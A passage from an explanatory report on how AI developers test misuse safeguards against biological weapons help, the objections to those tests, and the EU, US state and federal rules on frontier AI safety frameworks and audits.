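Developers often sort models into broad tiers of ability, but two models in the same tier can differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. GovAI therefore recommends that safeguard requirements become stricter as that help increases within a tier. The uplift example supports this, since a new model that doubled attackers' success rates would raise the figure for the same filter from $25 million to $91 million. GovAI also recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards after new findings.

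The last two would protect legitimate science. As models become more capable, developers would give vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions and add other oversight to compensate.

GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly cover safeguards on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches how to combine all the layers into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker. These levels are preliminary, and GovAI's report has not gone through formal peer review.

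### Objections to these methods

Any threshold is hard to set when there is little data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does not name the best combination of safeguards because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. Developers can respond with cautious estimates, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution is "crying wolf" and burdens companies needlessly. A threshold is still useful if the developer publishes the range of results that its guesses allow, rather than a single figure such as $25 million, which would mislead.

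Publishing details can also help attackers. A list of test questions could reveal which routes to a weapon experts consider most promising, and a description of the layers could show where to attack. The UK institute's answer is to share different amounts with different parties. Developers can publish rates, numbers of attempts and definitions of success with little risk, and show the prompts only to trusted testers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological abilities, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard suggests that agreement on what to disclose is possible, though it doesn't cover everything a safeguard test would need.

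The hardest objection to answer is that developers assess their own systems. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer chooses T, hires the red team and relies on "expert assessment" for many of the supporting claims. Companies' safety policies have a similar weakness. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared 12 of them. All 12 included safeguards for deployed models and allowed for later changes to the policy, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Outside testers can check a result, but if the company chose a weak threshold, they may confirm only that the result meets it.

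### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, document the results and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

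Under the code, companies should define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They should also have safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. They must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations have the necessary skills.

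In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and already in force, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*.

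The main duties in Illinois apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies' frameworks must explain how they use independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. These duties and the required audits don't begin until 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists an earlier provision that could affect claims about filters. From 1 January 2027, developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks.

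The audits check whether a company complies with its own framework. If the invented company's framework tolerated useful answers to 50 of 100 weapons questions, an auditor could still find that the company had fully complied. The law requires companies to describe how they incorporate recognised standards, which would limit this problem if a demanding standard for safeguards existed. None of these laws sets a maximum miss rate or a minimum amount of red-teaming. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation increasingly relies on company frameworks to hold developers to account, so the quality of those frameworks matters more than when they were purely voluntary.

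In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposes the audits, objecting that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The criticism is fair, and a standard like GovAI's would partly address it. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports another industry group's complaint that audits would be too expensive for startups, but the bill's revenue threshold excludes nearly all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

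The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A single fine is therefore unlikely to outweigh the profit from launching a model on time, though a company could lose customers if it were publicly found to have ignored its own safety rules.

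The federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation. President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most advanced models for safety inspections, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. He had earlier issued an order discouraging states from regulating AI. Companies can decline the inspections. But the suspension of Fable 5 showed that the government can use export controls to force a model off the market, even when there is no published test the model has to pass.
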